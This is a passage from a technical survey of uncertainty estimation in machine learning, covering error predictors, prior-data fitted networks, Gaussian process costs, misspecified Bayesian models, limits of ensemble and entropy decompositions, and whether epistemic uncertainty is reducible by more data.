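| Density and variance | 0.419 | 0.447 |
| Density and membership | 0.403 | 0.421 |
| Variance and membership | 0.401 | 0.419 |
| Image, density and variance | 0.382 | 0.397 |
| Image alone | 0.352 | 0.376 |

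The error predictor did worst when given only the image, and adding the image to density and variance made them less useful. Including x did help on the one-dimensional function. An image has thousands of pixel values, which give an error predictor many more ways to overfit than a single number does.

The last test was to predict how strongly pairs of cancer drugs reinforce each other, using 1,385 pairs tested on one cell line. DUE, one of the competing methods, puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network.

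| Method | Correlation with actual error | Log-likelihood per example | Outcomes inside the 68% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.14 | −20.1 | 11.4% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.30 | −14.3 | 10.8% |
| DUE | 0.12 | −13.0 | 15.2% |
| DEUP | 0.47 | −3.5 | 36.1% |

DEUP was clearly the best of the four, but its intervals still contained only about half as many outcomes as they should have. Its predicted errors also included the noise, because Lahlou and colleagues had no repeated experiments to estimate it from.

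Even a perfect estimate of excess risk might not be the best guide to which examples to label. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested this by choosing examples according to the current model's true excess risk. On a dataset of faces labelled with ages, this gave lower test error than random choice for all fourteen uncertainty methods, but for ten of them, the method's own estimate of epistemic or total uncertainty did even better. On five other image datasets with one label per image, choosing by true excess risk gave higher final accuracy than random choice on four, but lower accuracy over the whole course of training on four. This is probably because excess risk measures how wrong the model is on an input, not how much labelling that input would improve its predictions on other inputs.

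### When the input alone is enough

An error predictor does not strictly need the training data as an input, because once training is finished, D is constant and ER(x, D) is just a function of x. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) makes the related point that DEUP measures the risk of one predictor, not an average over the datasets or hypotheses that might have produced it. With enough held-out losses in every region, a flexible error predictor would learn this risk from x alone, and the density and variance would not improve its predictions. DEUP's algorithm for a fixed training set uses only x.

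This argument holds for many deployed models. A company that retrains a classifier once a month and has thousands of recent labelled examples can fit a new error predictor each time. Refitting becomes a problem when the data grow one example at a time, because each new version of the model requires its own set of out-of-sample losses.

The argument also fails for inputs unlike any in the held-out set. In the earlier comparison of a line and a Gaussian process, all the data were at x = 1 and x = −1. If the held-out examples came from the same two points, the predicted error at x = 5 would depend entirely on how the error predictor extrapolates. A decision tree, for instance, would repeat the error it had learned for x = 1. The test images in the image experiment also came from outside the region where errors had been observed, so density and variance predicted losses better than the image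 did, even though the training set was fixed.

Training-data density helps an error predictor with unfamiliar inputs only if the predictor was trained on examples from low-density regions. If every held-out example comes from a densely covered region, the predictor has to extrapolate in density instead of in x. Lahlou and colleagues obtained low-density examples by leaving out whole classes, but this approach assumes that unfamiliar inputs in deployment will resemble an omitted class.

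An error predictor fails differently when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) studies a DEUP-style error predictor for a stock-ranking model and calls it "regime-blind". Suppose the model's expected error on a certain kind of stock is 0.1 in calm markets and 0.5 in turbulent ones, and four fifths of the past data come from calm markets. The error predictor learns the average, 0.18, and predicts it in both conditions. If the inputs look the same in both, a density estimate would not reveal the change, but recent outcomes would. *When Alpha Breaks* handles this with a separate control that can suspend the whole strategy, and uses the error predictor only to limit individual positions.

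### Networks that read the whole training set

A network can also take the training set itself as an input instead of a few features that describe it. Neural processes do this by mapping a set of labelled examples, called the context, to a predictive distribution at new inputs (*Neural Operator Processes for Probabilistic Operator Learning under Partial Observations*, 2026). The context can have any size, and the order of its examples does not affect the prediction. Training uses many related tasks, so the network learns how to learn from a small dataset.

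Many neural processes also compress the context into a distribution over a latent variable z. According to *DnNP* (2026), z represents uncertainty about the whole function. Each value of z gives one function, so we can estimate epistemic uncertainty by drawing several values and comparing the predictions. But z has a fixed size, however many examples the context holds, so the network can lose details that matter for the error at a particular input.

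Prior-data fitted networks, or PFNs, learn from simulated datasets. Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, describe the procedure. A simulator draws a rule from a prior, generates examples from the rule, and splits them into a context and some queries. The network reads the context and predicts the queries' outcomes, and training minimises log loss over a great many such datasets. If p is the true Bayesian predictive distribution under the simulator's prior and q is the network's, the expected loss is

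constant + E[ KL( p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D) ) ]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss is lowest when q equals p for practically every input and dataset. The network never computes a posterior over rules, and its weights do not change when it receives a new dataset.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) trains a very small PFN on the same kind of problem as the opening example. The simulator draws a probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and generates a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes. The ideal network would output 0.5 with an empty context and 0.89 after 88 ones and 10 zeros, with the same weights both times.

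TabPFN is a widely used PFN for tables of data. Shi and colleagues show how strongly its predictions depend on the context. They used it 20 times to predict how the same mutation affects a protein's stability, each time with a different context of 100 examples drawn at random from 8,754. Six predictions were positive and 14 were negative. A different model, fitted to the full dataset, predicted a value slightly below zero.

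Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, point out that a PFN's output combines noise and ignorance, as the predictive distributions for coins A and B did. Examining how the forecast would change with more data can separate the two.

Starting from the forecast of 0.89 after 98 outcomes, we can draw an imaginary 99th outcome that is 1 with probability 0.89, add it to the data, update the forecast, draw the next outcome from the new forecast, and continue. The share of 1s eventually settles at some value. Repeating the procedure gives a different value each time, and the variance of these values equals the posterior variance, 0.00097. For coin A, which is known to be fair, the forecast never changes and the share always settles at 0.5. For coin B, the first imaginary toss determines all the others, so the share settles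 at 0 or 1.

The distribution of these final values is called a martingale posterior. *On Uncertainty Quantification for Near-Bayes Optimal Algorithms* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) proves that it approximates the ordinary Bayesian posterior for a much wider range of learning algorithms. The theorem requires that the algorithm perform almost as well as possible on average over some family of tasks, respond stably to small changes, and leave its estimate nearly unchanged on average when it learns from its own imaginary data. It does not cover deep networks.

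Large transformers often violate the last condition, and rerunning one for every imagined outcome is slow. Nagler and Rügamer therefore run the network once and update its forecast with a fixed formula. This takes seconds, but the formula uses only the initial forecast and the numbers of examples and features. Two inputs with the same forecast therefore get the same estimate of ignorance, even if one lies among the training data and the other is far away. *TabMGP* (2025) uses TabPFN's own rule at every step, so its estimates depend on how the network responds to new data. However, it estimates properties of a whole population, not the error at a single input.

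Shi and colleagues measure the effect of the context by changing it slightly. They predict each training outcome from the other folds, randomly flip the signs of the errors, and add them back to the predictions to get new outcomes for the same inputs. They feed many contexts made this way to the network and use the standard deviation of its predictions, s, to estimate how much a new context would change the prediction.

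Simpler methods estimated the variance poorly. When Shi and colleagues gave TabPFN 300 noisy points from a sine curve, resampling the context with replacement overestimated the variance by 64% on average, while using smaller subsets gave only 45% of the correct value. Even a correct variance would have missed part of the error, because the network was also biased. At one input, its predictions from 100 independent contexts averaged 0.566, while the true mean was 0.736.

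To allow for bias, they widen the usual 95% interval on each side by r, the largest change that any of the altered contexts caused:

prediction ± (1.96s + r)

On seven real tasks with small contexts, this raised coverage from 61–84% to 97–100%. The true means were unknown, so coverage is how often the intervals contained values from models fitted to much larger samples. The intervals were about twice as wide as they would have been if the true bias and variance were known. Shi and colleagues prove that r bounds the bias for a simple kernel method, but the evidence for TabPFN is experimental.

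### The cost of keeping all the data

A Gaussian process separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty without extra steps, but it is slow on large datasets. With n training examples, it has to invert an n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³, so twice as much data takes eight times as long. In a transformer that compares every training example with every other, the time grows as n².

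In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) timed a Gaussian process and TabPFN v2.5 on artificial functions. With 1,600 training points in 40 dimensions, fitting and applying the Gaussian process to one function took about 830 seconds on an ordinary processor. TabPFN v2.5 took about 118 seconds on the same processor and 4.8 seconds on a graphics card.

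Neither method was consistently more accurate. On that function, the Gaussian process had a much better interval score than TabPFN, 0.047 against 0.970. (The score is the width of a 95% interval plus a penalty for outcomes outside it, so lower is better.) On another function of the same size, TabPFN scored 1.071 and the Gaussian process 1.997. A different kernel improved the Gaussian process considerably on the second function, so the main problem there seems to have been the default prior rather than the amount of data.

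TabPFN's row limit has risen quickly, from 1,000 in the first version to 10,000 in the second, 100,000 in version 2.5, and a million, with up to 200 features, in version 3, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026). Version 3 condenses the distribution of each column into 128 summary vectors, but it still keeps one vector for every row and compares the rows with one another in its final stage. Going from 1,600 rows to a million would multiply the work in that stage by about 390,000. For an exact Gaussian process, the factor would be 244 million.

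The simplest way to save time is to drop some of the data. In the earlier example, the Gaussian process had 50 points at x = 1 and 50 at x = −1, and its variance at x = 1 was 0.0008. With one point at each place, the variance would be 0.038. That is the right error estimate for a predictor trained on only those two points, but dropping the data makes the predictor worse. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) notes that tabular networks' performance depends heavily on the number of examples they are given. If the predictor used all 100 points but the error estimate used only two, the estimate would be almost 50 times too high.

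Summarising can sometimes avoid this loss. If the noise variance is known, replacing the 50 labels at x = 1 with their average and their count loses no information. When every input is different, no such exact summary exists. Some networks instead retrieve the training examples closest to each query. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists one that can use a training set of any size because it processes only the retrieved neighbours.

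Large-scale Gaussian processes often replace the data with a smaller set of inducing points, which are artificial inputs chosen to represent the training set. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains that a standard version of this approximation treats inducing points much like real observations, so its error estimate can be too low at an inducing point with no training data nearby. In the extreme case, an approximation that counted an inducing point at x = 5 as a real observation would give a variance of 0.04 there instead of 1.0.

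Wenger and Pleiss (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, treat unfinished computation as a further source of uncertainty. They add a term to the exact posterior variance for what the algorithm has not yet computed from the data. They prove that the total is a tight worst-case bound on the squared error between the approximate mean and the true function. Stopping the calculation early therefore widens the error bars. This protects against overconfidence for a fixed kernel and settings, so it covers errors from unfinished computation but not from a poor choice of prior.

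## When plausible models agree and are all wrong

Posterior variance can underestimate error even when the computation is exact and the dataset is huge. It measures how much predictions differ among the hypotheses that fit the data. If the truth lies outside the learner's set of hypotheses, more data make the posterior concentrate on the closest hypothesis in the set. The variance then falls to zero, but the error remains because that hypothesis is still wrong.

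### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose inputs fall evenly between 0 and 2, the true mean is x² and the noise variance is 0.04. The learner uses the earlier straight-line model, y = wx + ε, with the correct noise variance and a prior variance of 1 on the slope. No slope is right, but one has the smallest average squared gap from the curve:

w\* = E[x³] / E[x²] = 2 / (4/3) = 1.5

Bayes' rule gives this slope more weight as examples arrive. On average, each example adds 0.17 to the log-odds of a slope of 1.5 against 1.6. After 1,000 examples, the posterior probability of 1.6 is close to zero, although 1.5 is also wrong.

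At x = 2, the line with slope 1.5 predicts 3 and the true mean is 4, so the excess risk is 1. Between 100 examples and a million, the posterior variance there falls from 0.0012 to 0.00000012, but the excess risk stays at about 1.

The variance also ranks inputs badly. The excess risk is zero at x = 1.5, where the line crosses the curve, and 0.25 at x = 0.5. But the line's posterior variance is proportional to x², so it is nine times higher at 1.5 than at 0.5.

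### Credible intervals around the wrong answer

*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a general version of this result. Under conditions on the prior and on the model's complexity, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. In the example, this is the slope with the smallest average squared gap. The theorem also covers nonparametric models. *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (Wang and Blei) shows that variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, also centres on the closest wrong hypothesis.

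A 95% credible interval is a range that contains a parameter with 95% posterior probability. If a smooth parametric model is correct and the dataset is large, the interval also contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that this guarantee fails for misspecified models. The interval is still centred correctly for estimating the best wrong hypothesis, but its width is generally wrong.

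The reason is that two different variances are involved. Let V be the curvature of the expected log-likelihood at the best parameter value, and let J be the variance of the log-likelihood's slope there, both for one example. With n examples,

posterior variance ≈ 1 / (nV)

actual variance of the estimate ≈ J / (nV²)

When the model is correct, J equals V and the two variances match. In the straight-line example, the posterior variance of the slope is about 0.03/n, but the estimate's variance across samples is 0.22/n. The gap between the line and the curve makes the residuals larger than the assumed noise, so the 95% interval contains 1.5 in only about 53% of samples.

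Kleijn and van der Vaart give a simpler example, a model that estimates a mean and assumes the observations have a variance of 1. If the variance is really 4, the model's 95% interval contains the true mean 67% of the time, and if it is 100, 16% of the time. If the variance is below 1, the interval is too wide and contains the true mean more than 95% of the time.

*Variational bagging* (2025) proposes a remedy based on bagging, which refits a model to resampled versions of the data. But correcting the interval's width only helps locate the best wrong hypothesis. At x = 2, an interval of the correct width would still shrink around 3 and exclude 4.

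Some wrong assumptions do less harm. The 2006 paper shows that a learner with a suitable nonparametric prior on the regression function can recover the true function even when it wrongly assumes that the noise is Gaussian. The harm depends on whether the closest hypothesis gets the quantity of interest right.

### Why flexible models are also exposed

A Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel avoids the line's permanent error because, with enough data at every input, it can fit x² or any other continuous curve. But where data are missing, its variance depends on the kernel.

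Suppose the labels in the earlier dataset, which has 50 points at x = 1 and 50 at x = −1, average zero at both places. A Gaussian process with a length-scale of 1 has a posterior variance of 0.35 at x = 0. With a length-scale of 5, which makes slowly changing functions more probable, the variance is only 0.0012. Both processes predict 0 at x = 0, but if the true function is cos(πx/2), the correct value is 1. That error is 1.7 posterior standard deviations for the first process and 29 for the second.

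Fitting the length-scale to the data makes this worse. The marginal likelihood is 2.6 times higher for a length-scale of 5 than for a length-scale of 1, because a nearly flat function explains two equal averages better. As the length-scale grows, the marginal likelihood keeps rising and the variance at x = 0 falls towards 0.0004, so the fitted process has almost no uncertainty in a region where it has no data.

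Lahlou and colleagues begin with a similar failure in their paper on DEUP, a method that learns excess risk from observed errors. They fitted a Gaussian process to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, the true function went far outside the process's error bars. They then added five points and fitted a second process, whose standard deviation was almost zero everywhere. Its uncertainty did not show that the first process had been overconfident in the gap, or that a learner should explore there.

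Limited computation can also exclude the right answer. Lahlou and colleagues point out that the functions a network can reach depend on its prior and computing budget as well as its architecture. Early stopping, explicit regularisation and the tendencies of gradient descent can all leave some of a network's capacity unused, especially when data are scarce. If the members of an ensemble train under the same restrictions, they can all learn the same biased function.

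### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, separate five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- Approximation error is the gap between the best hypothesis the model can represent and the truth. (Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this model uncertainty.)
- Estimation bias is the gap between that best hypothesis and the average result of training, for example because regularisation makes every fitted function too smooth.
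- Data uncertainty is the variation between predictors trained on different samples.
- Procedural uncertainty is the variation that comes from random choices in training, such as the initial weights or the order of the examples.
- Distributional uncertainty comes from differences between the training data and the data on which the model is used.

The variance of a posterior or ensemble measures at most the data and procedural parts of epistemic uncertainty. Approximation error and estimation bias shift all the predictions together, so comparing the predictions cannot reveal these errors. Regularisation can make the uncertainty estimate look better by reducing variance while increasing bias.

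### How bias turns into noise

In regression, many networks output both a mean m(x) and a noise variance s(x). Training minimises the average of

(y − m(x))² / 2s(x) + ½ log s(x)

For a given m(x), the best s(x) is the average squared error at that input:

s(x) = σ²(x) + (μ(x) − m(x))²

This is the pointwise risk, but the standard decomposition counts it as noise. If the straight-line model could also learn a variance at each input, it would estimate a noise variance of 1.04 at x = 2, where the true value is 0.04. If it learned one variance for all inputs, it would estimate 0.24, of which 0.20 comes from the gap between the line and the curve.

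The total can therefore be right even when the split is wrong. The expected squared error of 1.04 at x = 2 is correct, which is enough for someone deciding whether to rely on the prediction. But attributing that error to noise would mislead someone deciding whether a better model could help, because nearly all of the supposed noise would disappear if the model could fit a curve. Repeated outcomes at the same inputs would reveal the mistake, since they would show a noise variance of only 0.04.

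Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the effect with outcomes that follow

y = sin( 1 / (5(x + 0.16)³) ) + ε

for x between 0 and 1, with a noise variance of x⁴. To the left of 0.4, the function oscillates more than seven times and has little noise. To the right, it is smooth but noisy. Only about 18 of every 100 training points fall on the left.

An ensemble of networks failed to follow the oscillations. Its noise estimate was much too high on the left, where there was almost no noise, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. A reader of the two estimates would have concluded that the left side was unpredictable, when the networks had just not learned it. As the training set grew from 100 to 500 examples, the noise estimates improved on average over all inputs but remained too high on the left.

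### Why each method captures only part of the variance

Even the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from variance is hard to measure in full. If D is the training set and γ stands for the random choices in training, the variance of a trained predictor at x is

Var(f(x)) = E_D[ Var_γ(f(x)) ] + Var_D( E_γ[f(x)] )

The first term comes from the training procedure and the second from the data. The members of an ordinary ensemble all train on the same dataset, so their disagreement estimates only the first. For example, fitting a straight line by least squares has a single solution, so every member ends up with the same line and the ensemble's variance is zero. This happens even if the dataset has only three points and a new sample would give a very different line.

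Bootstrap ensembles train each member on a resampled version of the data, which captures some of the second term. But resampling can't add examples from regions the original sample missed. Many approximations to a neural network's posterior have a different limit, because they describe only the weights near one good solution.

To measure the full variance, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 independent datasets from the formula above and trained ten networks on each. The table compares this reference with several methods. Bias is the average deviation from the true mean.

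| Method | Variance, 100 examples | Bias, 100 examples | Variance, 500 examples | Bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.194 | 0.008 | 0.172 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
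| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.133 | 0.487 | 0.115 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.179 | 0.378 | 0.129 |

With 100 examples, the ensemble's variance was 0.007, about a sixth of the reference variance. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.08, well below the ensemble's average bias of 0.147. The Gaussian process, an approximate version with a fitted kernel, had the same small variance at both sample sizes, and its bias barely fell. Its kernel probably could not suit both halves of the function, since it uses one length-scale for both the rapid oscillations and the smooth part.

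However, the last three methods all gave estimates above the reference variance with 100 examples, and the last two still did with 500. Jiménez and colleagues say the Bayesian estimates were high because the methods failed to learn the function, not because they measured its variance better.

The pattern was similar for New York taxi journeys, where the task was to predict the logarithm of the duration. The 1.2 million journeys were divided into 100 separate training sets, and five networks were trained on each. The average variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. An ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave an estimate of 0.0083, close to the procedural part alone. The Gaussian process gave 0.0636 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 0.1148, both far too high.

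Jiménez and colleagues still accept the use of these estimates in high-stakes decisions if developers acknowledge the limitations and users fully understand them. They recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and using several methods together. They advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that learning could remove, but their own results show that this is unsafe for methods that can greatly overestimate variance.

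### Why disagreement shrinks in larger networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks had lower epistemic uncertainty. One might expect it to be higher, because a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and single networks with dropout, on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, varying the size of the networks and the number of training examples.

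On the digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew, even with the training set held fixed. On CIFAR-10, it was unexpectedly low for large networks trained on little data, where it should have been highest. For those networks, images of house numbers had lower epistemic uncertainty than ordinary test photographs, so using the estimate to detect unfamiliar images was worse than guessing. The same happened with small networks trained on a lot of data, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

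*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers a possible explanation. Suppose someone trains many networks, divides them into groups of M, and averages the predictions within each group. The variance between the group averages is 1/M of the variance between individual networks. If single networks have a variance of 0.04, averages of 16 have a variance of 0.0025. The variance falls even though the networks have learned nothing new, because most of their disagreement is now within the groups, where comparing group averages does not detect it.

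Kirsch confirmed this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Combining them into larger groups reduced the mutual information between groups and made that measure slightly worse at detecting house numbers. He suggests a wide network may average many internal predictors in the same way. To test this, he used masks to extract ten smaller networks from one wide network trained on MNIST. Together, the ten recovered most of the mutual information of a fully trained ensemble. Kirsch says this fits the hypothesis but does not prove it.

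Smaller uncertainty estimates can rank inputs just as well as larger ones. In Kirsch's MNIST experiments, wider networks had lower mutual information on both digits and pictures of clothing, but they detected the clothing slightly better. A threshold chosen for a small network could still fail on a larger one, because the larger network's estimates are lower overall.

### Limits built into the entropy decomposition

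Part of the decline comes from the arithmetic of the entropy decomposition, which counts the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions as noise and the rest of the total entropy as epistemic uncertainty. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that a finite ensemble cannot produce every combination of noise and epistemic uncertainty.

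Suppose five networks each assign probabilities to two classes. If every network gives one class a probability of 1, the noise term is zero, and the smallest possible disagreement is a four-to-one split, which gives an epistemic term of 0.72 bits. A smaller nonzero epistemic term is possible only if at least one network gives both classes some probability, which raises the noise term above zero.

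For example, suppose four of five networks give the first class a probability of 100% and the fifth gives it 90%. The average prediction is 98%, with an entropy of 0.141 bits. The noise term is 0.094 bits and the epistemic term only 0.048, even though the entropy is above zero only because the fifth prediction differs from the rest. This is the smallest noise term possible for five predictions with the same total entropy. Fifty networks could reach the same average if 49 gave the first class 100% and one gave it 0%, and then all 0.141 bits would be epistemic.

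Christensen and colleagues prove the exact boundary for two classes and conjecture it for more. The noise term along this boundary is at most 1/N bits for an ensemble of N networks, so larger ensembles are less restricted. The limit matters most when predictions are confident, because the noise term must exceed the epistemic term when both are close to zero. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in this range.

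In experiments with image classifiers of 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total entropy fell to about 20% in the largest models, even as accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar classes improved. Adding ensemble members raised the share. The noise term often detected unfamiliar classes better than the epistemic term did, although this is the task the epistemic term should suit best. Christensen and colleagues say the boundary is only one cause of the fall in the epistemic share.

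### How strongly the two estimates are linked

Estimates of noise and epistemic uncertainty often rank inputs in much the same order. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, examined how much of this correlation is avoidable. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the entropy decomposition gave rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two estimates for all twelve methods tested.

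Some correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates is legitimate, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones and a model therefore has less experience with them. To estimate this effect, the researchers compared epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators, and got correlations of at most 0.45. The rest of the correlation therefore seems to come from the methods.

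Choosing a separate estimator for each task worked better. The researchers paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. The correlation between the two was only 0.15. The distance was unrelated to annotator disagreement and was the best detector of mildly corrupted images. But the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared on stronger ones.

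### Studies in which the estimates differ

Other results show that the estimates can carry useful and partly separate information. With at least a thousand CIFAR-10 training images, the epistemic uncertainty of Fellaji and Pennerath's ensembles fell as the training set grew, as expected. With large training sets, it was clearly higher for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones.

*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) plots estimates of noise and epistemic uncertainty for pictures of facial expressions. Faces on which annotators disagreed tended to have high noise estimates, while unfamiliar inputs tended to have high epistemic estimates. The two were only partly separated, since annotator disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the noise estimate and 0.59 with the epistemic estimate.

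How well uncertainty estimates work can also depend on what they are used for. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) describes a model that labels emotions in text and samples its weights from an approximate posterior. Across 23 emotions, its noise estimates correlated with annotator disagreement at about 0.5 on validation data and 0.34–0.42 on test data. But when the next examples to label were chosen using mutual information from the same posterior, performance collapsed, while it remained stable when they were chosen at random.

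*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty most clearly. Its model judges attributes of a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, before predicting an overall label. Five output heads make these judgements, and the variance between them is the epistemic estimate. A separate head learns to predict how often human annotators could not determine an attribute.

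On restaurant reviews, the epistemic estimate correlated with the model's errors at 0.29, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary ensemble. The noise estimate correlated with annotator uncertainty at 0.79. The model was right 57% of the time when the heads disagreed about a text that the noise estimate marked as clear. It was right 86% of the time when they agreed about a text marked as ambiguous, a difference that a single uncertainty score would have hidden.

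The separation depends on extra information from annotators. Without the head trained on their answers, the correlation with annotator uncertainty fell from 0.79 to 0.36. The five other heads use the same frozen language model, so if its representation leaves out something important, they can all give the same wrong answer.

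## Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

A learner can have the right hypotheses, compute its posterior exactly and still gain nothing from more training data. The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty does not account for this case. In Kendall and Gal's 2017 version, epistemic uncertainty is "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Robin Young tests that definition on a very small problem in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*.

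### One coin to toss, another to predict

The problem has two possible inputs, 0 and 1. At input 0, the label is a fair coin toss. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has no effect at input 0. Every training example has input 0, but the learner has to predict the label at input 1.

In the earlier coin example, suppose the learner has to predict coin B, which has either two heads or two tails, but can toss only coin A, which is fair. Any sequence of n tosses of coin A has probability (1/2)ⁿ under both hypotheses about coin B, so Bayes' rule leaves each hypothesis at 1/2. After a million tosses of coin A, the forecast is still 0.5 and the mutual information between the outcome and J is still 1 bit. One toss of coin B would reduce the mutual information to zero.

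*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a player choosing between roulette wheels without knowing how each one works. The player can learn by watching, but watching one wheel doesn't help predict another if the two have nothing in common. Similarly, a drug trial that enrols only adults would not reveal an unknown factor that affects how children respond but not how adults do.

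### Why the measure and the definition conflict

Young proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both of these common statements:

- Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the outcome and the hypothesis.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

The mutual-information measure assigns coin B 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty and no noise. That bit never shrinks, so it does not meet the definition of epistemic uncertainty. If noise is the only other category, the bit must be noise, which contradicts the measure's noise term of zero.

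Young argues that if "reducible" means reducible in principle by some data, which could include a toss of coin B, then reducibility depends on which data the learner can collect. Young adds that common practice relies on a stricter reading, in which more data from the same source must reduce the uncertainty. Researchers validate estimates of epistemic uncertainty by showing that they fall as the training set grows, and one widely used estimator has this fall built into its formula. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source, which would not reduce the uncertainty about coin B.

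A learner that can choose any input, and picks the one whose label has the highest mutual information with the hypothesis, would choose input 1 first. Its uncertainty remains only if input 1 is unavailable, so the example is not an argument against active learning in general.

### Noise, more data and different data

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts. Noise is what would remain if the learner knew J. Sample-reducible uncertainty is what unlimited examples from the training source would remove, and mechanism-reducible uncertainty is what only a different source of data could remove. Let EU(n) be the expected mutual information after n examples. Let EU_same be the lowest value it could reach with unlimited further examples from the same source, and EU_other the lowest value it could reach with a wider choice of sources. Then

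sample-reducible uncertainty = EU(n) − EU_same

mechanism-reducible uncertainty = EU_same − EU_other

The table shows the division in bits for the earlier coins, before the learner has seen any tosses. Coin C has an unknown probability of heads, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the last row, the label at input 1 differs from J 10% of the time.

| Coin to predict | Coin the learner can toss | Noise | Reducible by more of the same data | Reducible only by different data |
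|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | C | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, with 10% label noise | A | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |

The forecast is 0.5 in every row. Mutual information separates noise from ignorance. But it is 1 bit in both the second and fourth rows, even though the learner should toss the same coin again in one case and find a different coin in the other.

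### How much a little overlap helps

Training data often contain a few examples from the unfamiliar region. Suppose a fraction η of the examples have input 1, and their labels have no noise. The first such example reveals J, so the expected epistemic uncertainty after n examples is (1 − η)ⁿ bits. If η is 0.001, 0.90 bits remain after 100 examples, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.007 after 5,000.

For any η above zero, the uncertainty eventually vanishes, as the usual definition requires. But the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/η, so a learner with n examples benefits little unless η is at least about 1/n.

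If labels at input 1 are wrong with probability ε, one of them is no longer enough. Young proves that after k labels from input 1, the remaining epistemic uncertainty is at most ρᵏ nats, where

ρ = 2√(ε(1 − ε))

With ε = 0.1, ρ is 0.6. The exact uncertainty starts at 0.368 nats and falls to 0.146 after one label and 0.0008 after ten. (A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

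When these labels make up only a fraction η of the training data, at least a quarter of the initial epistemic uncertainty remains while nη(1 − 2ε)² is below 1/2. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, this holds for the first 781 examples. Ten labels collected deliberately from input 1 would therefore reduce the uncertainty far more than several hundred from the usual source.

### When familiar data raise epistemic uncertainty

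Young also derives the exact value of an extra observation Z for predicting an outcome Y\*. The expected fall in epistemic uncertainty is

I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y\*, D)

The first term is how much Z reveals about the hidden variable J. The second is how much Z would still reveal about J to someone who already knew Y\*. The proof uses the fact that Y\* and Z together give the same information about J in whichever order they arrive:

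I(J; Y\* | D) + I(J; Z | Y\*, D) = I(J; Z | D) + I(J; Y\* | Z, D)

Rearranging the terms gives the formula, which shows why an informative observation can have no value. Suppose J consists of two independent bits, the outcome equals the first, and Z equals the second. Observing Z gives one bit of information about J, but it would give the same bit to someone who already knew the outcome, so its value is 1 − 1 = 0. An active learner that maximises information about its hypotheses could still choose to observe Z.

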